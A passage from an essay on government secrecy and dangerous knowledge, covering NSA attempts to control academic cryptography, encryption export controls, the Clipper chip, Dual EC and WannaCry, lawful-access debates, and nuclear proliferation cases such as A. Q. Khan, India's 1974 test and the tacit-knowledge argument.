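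Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography because fewer people needed it. Anyone building a computer network had to find a way to distribute keys, so public-key cryptography met a common commercial need. Differential cryptanalysis was useful only for breaking modern ciphers. Before DES, few people outside government were trying to do that, and they had few ciphers to practice on. DES gave academics an important cipher to attack, and working on it helped train the people who eventually rediscovered the technique.

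Leaks were a smaller danger. Coppersmith names ten IBM developers, and even at the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, ten people would have had only about a 4 percent chance of exposing the secret in sixteen years. But the United States had the method to itself for at most sixteen years, and perhaps for less, because a Soviet cryptographer who found it would not have published it.

### Warnings, secrecy orders and a voluntary bargain

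Once academics were doing cryptography, the NSA first tried to influence their funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation, which had funded Hellman. The foundation let the NSA comment on the technical merits of proposals but refused to give it any control over grants.

In July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer went further by writing, on plain paper, to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. He warned that many of the papers needed government approval under arms export rules. According to the NSA history, the agency had been considering this approach, but Meyer acted on his own. A journalist at *Science* quickly traced him to his employer, and the Senate decided to hold hearings. The symposium went ahead. Stanford's lawyers worried about two of Hellman's students,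 who had less protection than a tenured professor, so Hellman presented their papers himself.

Patent law gave the government a stronger tool, the secrecy order, which it can place on a patent application to forbid the inventor from disclosing the invention. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months, which suggests that secrecy orders work less well on inventors who publicize them.

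Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director just as Meyer sent his letter, asked senior staff for options. One group argued for doing nothing, because any public discussion would make other countries more aware of their weak codes and lead them to buy better ones. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Inman first chose legislation, and his lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. The White House and much of Congress wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research, and the bill did not advance.

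In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. A slide from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, quotes his warning that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" could seriously damage both foreign intelligence collection and the protection of American secrets. He accepted that the government should restrict only the hardest cases and asked researchers to help identify them. But the NSA could not prove a paper would do harm without revealing which foreign codes it could break. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes researchers who saw the agency's efforts as a threat to their free speech and their own work as a way to protect individual privacy.

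Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, was more persuasive in person. At Berkeley a hostile faculty argued with him for an hour until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth. The faculty wanted a neutral broker. The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. A five-member board, with the agency's members in the minority, could review disputed cases. Hellman voted for the plan, while Davida opposed any controls on academic work.

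The NSA asked for very few changes, and they were usually easy to make. The agency also helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications and began to fund academic cryptography. According to the agency's history, the threat to free speech was more imagined than real. That seems right, but a review that changed so little can't have protected many secrets either, and an author with a damaging result could decline to submit it. The arrangement mainly gave the agency early notice of academic findings and a civil relationship with the researchers.

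### Export controls and the Bernstein case

The arms-export rules lasted longer. Companies needed a license to sell strong encryption abroad, and in the 1990s they could get quick approval for mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The 56-bit key of DES has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using the idle time of about 250 computers.

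Foreigners could still obtain the science despite these limits, because anyone could read it in a library. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, even though its export was restricted. The limits also did not stop individuals from distributing encryption software. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program that gave ordinary users strong public-key encryption, and it soon appeared on computers abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges.

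The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption, because large American software companies shipped weakened versions to foreign customers and many people used whatever came with their browser. Intelligence agencies presumably read more messages in the meantime. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

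Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995. He had written a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, into a method of encryption. The government did not restrict exports of hash functions, so Snuffle showed how arbitrary the boundary was. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he would need a license as an arms dealer.

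The district court held in 1996 that computer source code is speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The court withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, though lawyers often cite it as the end of the matter. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules, allowing companies to export retail products with strong encryption after a review and programmers to post source code after notifying officials. The rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code.

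Bernstein's lawsuit made the controls harder to defend in court, but commerce probably mattered as much. By then, foreign competitors were already selling the strong encryption that the government was trying to keep exclusive, and American companies complained that they were losing sales as a result.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let everyone have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm. Each chip had its own key, which the government split in two and placed with two agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a line could ask both agencies for their halves. This arrangement, called key escrow, resembles the threshold schemes Shamir invented, with two shares that are both needed to recover the key.

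At the start of every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its identity and the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could read them. The receiving chip would not work unless it received a valid block, which it recognized by a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device that used the same system. He found that because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. This took about 40 minutes on average, and the police could learn nothing from the resulting block.

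Blaze's method let users keep the government's strong encryption while shutting the government out, which defeated the purpose of the chip. It did not let them listen to other people's calls. The NSA had kept the algorithm secret partly to stop anyone from building compatible devices without escrow, but that secrecy could not protect a weak checksum in a chip anyone could buy and test. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire compares such a defense to a hidden pit, which may catch the first trespasser, but the others then learn to walk around it.

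A longer checksum would have fixed the flaw but would not have persuaded people to buy the chip. Foreign customers did not want to give the US government their keys, and criminals could choose another product. The government bought most of the few devices sold, and the project had collapsed by 1996. Britain considered something similar. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ pressed the government before the 1997 election to ban public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys.

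### "Nobody but us"

The Clipper chip's built-in way to decrypt messages was public, but intelligence agencies have also relied on secret weaknesses, assuming that nobody else could use them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, explained in 2013 that if exploiting a weakness takes enormous computing power or some other rare ability, the agency may decide that only it can do so and leave the weakness in place. Officials call this "nobody but us".

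The key length of DES is an early example. According to the NSA history, officials discussed whether a standard could resist every attack except a search of all possible keys, which would require very expensive equipment. The agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine able to search all the keys in a day would cost about $20 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The advantage was bound to shrink because it depended on the price of computers, but it lasted for perhaps twenty years.

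Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, seemed to offer more durable exclusive access. The US government made it a standard in 2006, after the NSA had promoted it. Its designers had to choose certain fixed numbers, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose them could have kept a matching secret and used it to predict the output. No outsider could work out that secret from the standard. If the NSA had it, as documents leaked by Snowden suggested in 2013, then its access was mathematically exclusive.

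Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with a fixed number of its own. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in its software. Outside researchers worked out that in 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's number with another. Whoever chose the new number could secretly decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers, who included American government agencies. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators suspected hackers working for the Chinese government.

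The design already had room for a secret key, so the intruder could substitute their own by changing one number, without solving the underlying mathematics. Nobody has shown that the NSA could read Juniper's traffic before the change, and an intruder able to alter the code could have sabotaged it in other ways. But such sabotage would have been easier to notice than a change to a number that looks random anyway. In 2018 the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a report on the lessons of the affair, but it later said it could not find the report.

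The NSA lost a different kind of exclusive access in the WannaCry case. It had found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used the tool for more than five years, and some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report. Former employees told the newspaper that the tool produced extraordinary intelligence. After the Shadow Brokers stole it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

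On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts, and doctors had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, which they attributed to the Russian military, used the same exploit and did far more financial damage.

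The NSA was not solely responsible, because many victims had not installed a fix that had been available for two months. But if it had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been vulnerable, and the tool would have been much less useful to a thief. The agency may even have been right for most of those years that nobody else could exploit the flaw, but that judgment did not cover whether its own staff and computers could keep the tool safe.

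When an agency keeps a software flaw secret, it gains the intelligence, while hospitals and companies bear most of the harm if the secret gets out. Swire argues that government bodies, which face no market test, tend to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society. In 2017 the US government published rules for several departments to review such flaws together. This should help a little, but outsiders still can't see most of the decisions.

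### Lawful access

The newest form of the dispute concerns end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys. The company running the service can't read its customers' messages, even with a warrant. Hannigan argued in 2016 that a minority of terrorists and criminals were abusing services everyone else used, and that police pursuing a known suspect could not wait for a perfect solution. He wanted companies to hand over readable data where this was practicable, elected representatives to set the limits, and engineers from both sides to work out the methods together. He did not ask for a ban or mandatory back doors.

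He also cited Bletchley Park, where codebreakers exploited a few flaws in the German Enigma machine and saved thousands of lives. This is a good argument for using existing weaknesses and for the value of even temporary access. It is a weaker argument for building permanent access into a product, because the codebreakers didn't have to put the flaws into Enigma or protect its lawful users.

Fifteen computer scientists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, had argued against requiring companies to give police access to encrypted messages in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Secure systems now often delete each key after use, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. But a company that must give police access to old messages has to keep a usable key somewhere, and the stored keys would attract the best-equipped attackers. Any access system also adds complicated code, which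 contains mistakes. A company that opened its system to one government would face the same demand from others, including governments that use such access against dissidents.

Intruders have gained access to systems built for legal wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the interception features of a Greek mobile network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In a much larger case, American officials discovered in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and, in some of them, reached systems used for court-ordered surveillance. That December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

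Cryptographers have not proved that a safe system for government access to encrypted messages is impossible, and officials have rarely proposed one in enough detail to test. In November 2018, two GCHQ specialists made an exception with an essay on possible principles for such access. According to Robert Hannigan's website, it began a lengthy debate among leading cryptographers and privacy specialists. The GCHQ specialists suggested that a company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's conversation, which would leave the encryption itself intact. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation, and that once the software could do this, anyone who took control of the company's servers could do it too.

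The evidence so far favors the cryptographers' case against permanent access. Clipper, Juniper and the telephone networks all failed in ways their builders had not planned for. Police can instead exploit existing flaws in a particular suspect's phone. This is slow and expensive, and it gives the authorities a reason to leave flaws unrepaired, but it doesn't put the same weakness in every customer's phone.

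Governments still seek access to encrypted data. In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by its strongest cloud encryption, for which Apple holds no keys. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order, but the *Washington Post* reported it within weeks. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain rather than build a way in, though customers elsewhere kept it. American officials objected because the order could have given Britain access to Americans' data. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users.

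The European Union was divided too. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on lawful access to data, promising a separate plan on encryption in 2026 and new decryption tools for the EU's police agency from 2030. The Commission called for ways to give police access without weakening security, but it did not identify a design that would do so. In November 2025 the EU's member states agreed on a position on child-abuse material, leaving out an earlier plan to make services scan private messages.

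## Partners and specialists who changed sides

Governments have shared dangerous knowledge with one another as well as hiding it. After the Second World War, the nuclear powers helped other countries build reactors, train scientists and sometimes work on weapons, expecting the recipients to stay friendly or at least peaceful. Some recipients became rivals, and some passed the knowledge on.

### When the insider is a state

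Britain lost access to American nuclear information while it was still an ally. The American and British governments agreed in 1943 to work on the bomb together, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second agreement to continue after the war. Roosevelt told almost nobody about the second agreement, and after he died, American officials could not find their copy, which someone had filed with his naval aide's papers. Congress knew of neither agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), whose rules on Restricted Data applied to every foreign country, including Britain.

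The law could not take away what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. By 1950 the two governments were discussing closer cooperation again, but the arrest of Klaus Fuchs wrecked the talks. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress relaxed the law to let the US government share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" by themselves. This condition made sense because telling a state what it already knows adds little danger.

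The Soviet Union gave China much more help, and regretted it sooner. From 1955 it trained Chinese scientists and helped China plan an enrichment plant and reactors. In October 1957 it promised a sample bomb with technical data. Nikita Khrushchev then began to worry that Mao seemed willing to risk a nuclear war, and he also wanted a test ban with the United States. In June 1959 Moscow told China that it would not send the sample, and in the summer of 1960 it called its experts home. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a weapon in October 1964. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

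The Soviet Union probably delayed the Chinese bomb by withdrawing its experts. But China kept its trained scientists and half-finished plants, while the Soviet Union lost whatever influence it had gained by helping. A supplier that may change its mind should therefore focus mainly on what the recipient could finish alone.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that nuclear countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Under the program that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States published much formerly secret science, supplied research reactors and trained foreign specialists, including more than a thousand from India. It hoped to gain influence over other countries' programs and get promises of peaceful use in return.

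In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. No inspectors checked, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects reactors, did not yet exist. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and on May 18, 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion with that plutonium.

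India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of the agreement, and India had disagreed. India's position had some basis, since the United States was also studying how to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosions. But in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb.

India's situation had changed since 1956. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. Soviet help to China thus made Canadian help to India more dangerous, although neither supplier could have done much about the other's decision. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, says the test also led the United States to push for a Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear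 exports.

### How much civilian help spreads weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was an exception, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He counted any transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes as cooperation. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann found the effect even for help that suppliers consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

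He argues that a country may accept reactors and training without wanting a bomb. The help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so the country's leaders are more tempted to build one if a threat appears later. A supplier who judges only the recipient's present intentions will miss this danger.

Four critics challenged the article in the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied in the same exchange (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Any study of this kind has trouble separating cause from effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. In India, for example, Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear program, seems to have wanted the option of a weapon early on, but the government did not decide to test one until years after the CIRUS reactor started up.

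Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics, had found in his own study, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), that the danger came from sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, bomb material or the plants that make it. If he is right, suppliers can keep building ordinary reactors as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fuhrmann's argument implies that withholding it would help but leave some of the risk.

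Nicholas Miller (2017) disputes the link on different grounds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He agrees that a nuclear power program makes a country more able to build a bomb. But he argues that the program also draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and depends on a few foreign suppliers, who would stop deliveries if they discovered weapons work. He finds that countries with power programs have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The two studies measure different things, though. CIRUS was a research reactor and supplied no electricity, so India could use it for a bomb without risking foreign supplies for many power stations.

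Both titles can also be true at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilian help raises a country's chance of starting a weapons program from 0.2 percent a year to 0.6 percent. The chance over twenty years then rises from about 4 percent to about 11 percent. Proliferation is still rare, since nearly nine in ten recipients don't start a program in that time. But a supplier that helps fifty countries should expect about four extra weapons programs, and it cannot tell in advance which recipients will start them.

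### A. Q. Khan's job in Amsterdam

India's test also prompted the most damaging known leak of civilian nuclear technology. A. Q. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist living in the Netherlands. An extract from David Albright's *Peddling Peril* describes how Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971, and the loss of the country's eastern half, shocked Khan and many of his countrymen. Four months after the Indian test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help build a bomb.

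Khan was well placed to do so. In May 1972 he had joined FDO, an engineering company in Amsterdam that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium. Urenco enriches uranium for power stations in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the useful kind from the rest. The same machines can produce material for a bomb. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. He had no clearance, but his employer let him go there many times. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the plant helping to translate German documents on a newer centrifuge.

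Khan's job was to strengthen metal parts, and a strict need-to-know rule would have limited him to information about that work. Dutch intelligence began to watch him early because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. Frits Veerman, who shared his office, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported him. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan to other work. He left for Pakistan in December, supposedly on holiday, and resigned from there.

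Veerman's warnings did more harm to him than to Khan. Veerman told the Dutch Socialist Party, in its article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), that the authorities had arrested him, questioned him for three days and ordered him to keep quiet. The same article cites Ruud Lubbers, the minister of economic affairs in the 1970s and later prime minister, who said in 2005 that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. This is one politician's recollection after thirty years. If it is accurate, the people watching Khan understood what he was doing and still thought they gained more by waiting.

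The Dutch government did not warn its partners either. In a House of Commons debate in December 1979, a member asked why the Dutch had not told Britain or West Germany for four years (Hansard, 1979). Margaret Thatcher answered the following month that a confidential Dutch report had examined how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Urenco's three governments shared the technology, so each depended on the other two to keep it secure and to admit any failure.

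The inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including how to manufacture a model that was then among the most advanced. People had assumed that he stole outdated designs. The Dutch radio program Argos disclosed the report's contents in 2005, and the archive Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) has kept the broadcaster's account.

Khan also knew which European companies made the parts. This let Pakistan buy components that its own workshops could not yet make, sometimes from Urenco's own suppliers, although most of the firms were ordinary manufacturers and a list of them looks harmless next to a blueprint. Export rules of the time did little to prevent this. According to a diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive, Dutch officials told American diplomats that they could not control engineering advice unless it was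 classified or came from a firm connected with the Dutch centrifuge program, even if they knew that the customer was a sensitive nuclear plant.

### The leak goes further

Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years of Khan's return and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was selling the technology himself. Kernenergie in Nederland records that in February 2004 he confessed to supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Deliveries to Libya, however, continued until 2003. Pakistan's government pardoned him, put him under house arrest and refused to let foreign investigators question him. It said he had acted without its approval. Khan later claimed that the army had known, and nobody outside Pakistan has been able to establish whether that is true.

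International inspectors recognized Urenco designs in Libya's and Iran's centrifuges. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Libya first received parts for at least 220 centrifuges that resembled Urenco's earliest model, then ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced type based on a second-generation Urenco design. Iran declared about 920 of the simpler kind. Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive, adds that Khan's network was still using suppliers and middlemen in the Netherlands almost thirty years after he left.

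Libya also handed over drawings of a nuclear weapon with notes in Chinese. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and Khan's network sold it on. A chain of help that began in Moscow in the 1950s thus reached Tripoli half a century later, and three of the governments in it did not want the country two steps further along to get the bomb.

A secret can keep spreading after it first leaks. The simple leak model doesn't account for this because it treats exposure as a single event. In Khan's case, Pakistan obtained the knowledge from an insider and then had insiders of its own, one of whom spread it further. A government that loses a secret to one rival therefore still has reason to care how well that rival protects it.

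### Why documents were not enough

By its own account, Libya had not enriched any uranium in its centrifuges when it gave up the program in December 2003. It had been receiving equipment since the 1990s and had the designs, the money and a willing supplier, but it lacked people who knew how to make the machines work.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this kind of skill matters throughout nuclear weapons work. They call it tacit knowledge, as opposed to the explicit knowledge in documents. A cook may follow a recipe exactly and still fail because she does not know how the dough should feel.

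The history of Los Alamos supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. According to an account of their work in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected producing the uranium or plutonium to be the hard part. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who described relying on judgment that neither theory nor computer programs could replace.

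If this is right, later countries could not just copy the bomb but had to reinvent part of it. The Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942. The Soviet Union, with stolen plans, took four from 1945, and Britain, with scientists who had been at Los Alamos, took almost six from January 1947. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries had less money than the United States and spent much of the time building plants to make plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, Michael Aaron Dennis lists what else a program needs, including chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

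MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the experienced designers died without training successors, the world would, in an important though limited sense, have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted to build one again would still have the documents and know it was possible, but would have to recover the skills by trial and error.

Other evidence suggests that the importance of tacit knowledge can be overstated. The three young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design without contact with experienced designers, though they did not have to build it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that small teams in several countries developed basic centrifuges with little or no foreign help. Better tools can also replace skill, as when a factory buys a machine that cuts metal more accurately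 than its best machinist could. The need for tacit knowledge therefore delays newcomers, and the length of the delay depends on how much they can buy and how much time they have to practice.

Which defectors matter depends partly on how much of the skill is held by people rather than written down. *Learning to build the bomb*, an article in Physics Today, is about where new nuclear states find their workforce. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that these states would hire its unemployed weapons scientists. If the skill is held mainly by people, that fear was reasonable, and paying the scientists to stay in their own countries was probably a better use of money than guarding old reports.

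### Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings, secrecy and science graduates. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring thousands. They had killed eight in a smaller attack the year before. From 1990 the cult had also tried to make biological weapons. It released the products several times, but is not known to have killed anyone with them.

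*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult's biological and chemical weapons programs, some of them on death row. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the two programs at the study's launch by saying that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel". The cult's leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses, while its chief chemist had graduate training in the right field. Even so, the cult never got its large chemical plant to work properly, and the agent it hurriedly made for the Tokyo attack was of poor quality.

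Danzig and colleagues show that the cult's organization made matters worse. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, chose the projects and rewarded devotion, so a scientist had little reason to report that his product did not work. Because the work was secret, few members could check it, and nobody could ask an outside expert. Secrecy harmed Aum in the same way it had harmed the uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

Skill at each step matters greatly in a project that fails if any one step fails. Suppose the project has five steps. A specialist who succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the project 59 percent of the time, while a beginner who succeeds at each step half the time completes it only 3 percent of the time. More money does little for the beginner unless it buys him practice or more attempts. With ten attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 27 percent. Aum had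 roughly five years before the police raided it. NTI warns that there are very few such cases from which to judge the danger.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 appear to be the opposite case. Someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself that July as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court tested the evidence.

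If the FBI was right, a single employee with ordinary laboratory equipment did what Aum could not do in five years. He had spent much of his career growing these bacteria to protect people from them. That work gave him the skill, the material and a place where nobody would find what he was doing strange. Investigators suggested that he had feared for the future of his vaccine work and wanted to show that it was needed. He had also helped the FBI examine the letters.

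The scientific evidence against Ivins is less certain than the FBI first claimed. Investigators had used rare genetic variants to trace the spores to a flask in his charge. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the bureau's laboratory methods. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) did not assess whether Ivins was guilty. The council's committee agreed that investigators had identified the right strain, but concluded that the science alone could not establish the source, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

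The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone. Their other evidence included Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory and his behavior under investigation. Some of his colleagues still doubted that he could have made so much powder without anyone noticing. Other people at Fort Detrick and at another laboratory that had received material from the flask also had access to the spores. Even if Ivins was innocent, the attacker probably worked in biodefense, because almost everyone who had both the material and the skill did.

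The Aum and Ivins cases suggest that a government should worry less about a curious stranger who reads a paper than about a trained specialist who turns against it. But they do not show that publishing is harmless, because a detailed method can make up for some missing skill, and better equipment reduces how much skill a beginner needs.

### Controlling materials instead of ideas

The first serious plan for nuclear arms control was based on the view that secrecy could not last. In January 1946 the US government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, with a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, acknowledged that the American monopoly depended partly on knowledge and that sharing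 this knowledge could speed up a rival. But it predicted that other countries would eventually acquire the knowledge themselves.

The report divided atomic work into safe and dangerous activities. It classed mining uranium, producing bomb material in quantity and making weapons as dangerous, and proposed that an international authority own and run them. Countries could do the rest, including most research, with few restrictions. In its covering letter, reproduced in the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee praised the plan for leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research.

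*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by State Department advisers, argues that inspection alone would not work because of rivalry between countries. If countries may legally run plants that can make either fuel or bombs, inspectors must judge what each plant's owners intend, while the owners have every reason to get as close to a bomb as the rules allow. If no country may run such a plant, inspectors only have to find one to prove a violation, and the builder still needs time to make a weapon.

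The plan relied partly on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with a related substance that makes it much harder to use in a weapon. After the report came out, General Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety this provided. Their statement, in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), warned against relying on denaturing alone, which only slowed the use of knowledge it had appeared to make harmless.

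In June 1946 the United States presented a revised plan to the United Nations that would have let it keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the weapons first. Each side was asking the other to accept the risk of being cheated, and the talks reached an impasse. A committee print of the U.S. Congress follows them in detail. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb project well under way, and its spies had given it a good idea of how to finish the work.

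Later arrangements still focused on materials but left the plants under national control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let IAEA inspectors count their nuclear material. Inspectors check records, seal containers and watch stores by camera, but the treaty doesn't try to stop students from learning nuclear physics.

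Supply controls work when a weapon needs something that is scarce, hard to make and easy to measure, and when its few suppliers agree on conditions. Nuclear weapons have mostly met those requirements, which helps explain why only nine countries have them although many more could work out a design. The United States could publish the Smyth Report and still have an advantage that other countries could not remove by reading it.

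Counting material fails if a country has hidden some of it. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons program elsewhere, in some cases right beside them. The IAEA then asked for wider powers to look for undeclared work, and many countries have granted them. A country can also learn what it needs while under inspection and then leave the treaty, as North Korea did. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

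New methods can make enrichment plants harder to find. A centrifuge plant is smaller and uses far less electricity than the plants of the 1940s, and laser enrichment might be even easier to hide. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* considers a laser process that GE Hitachi wanted to use commercially in the United States. Even if the company kept the details secret for decades, other countries might see from its profits that the method was worth developing. Refusing a license might not have kept the process secret either, because its inventors could have tried to take it elsewhere.

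This approach works much less well for bacteria and software. Bacteria are almost as easy to copy as a file, because a microbiologist can grow more from a tiny sample. Inspectors therefore have to watch people, equipment and orders instead.

### Giving rivals better locks

A country can be safer if its rival has certain nuclear knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The locks protect against thieves, mutinous officers and allies acting alone. A Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could fire was a danger to Americans, so they had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly for Soviet listeners.

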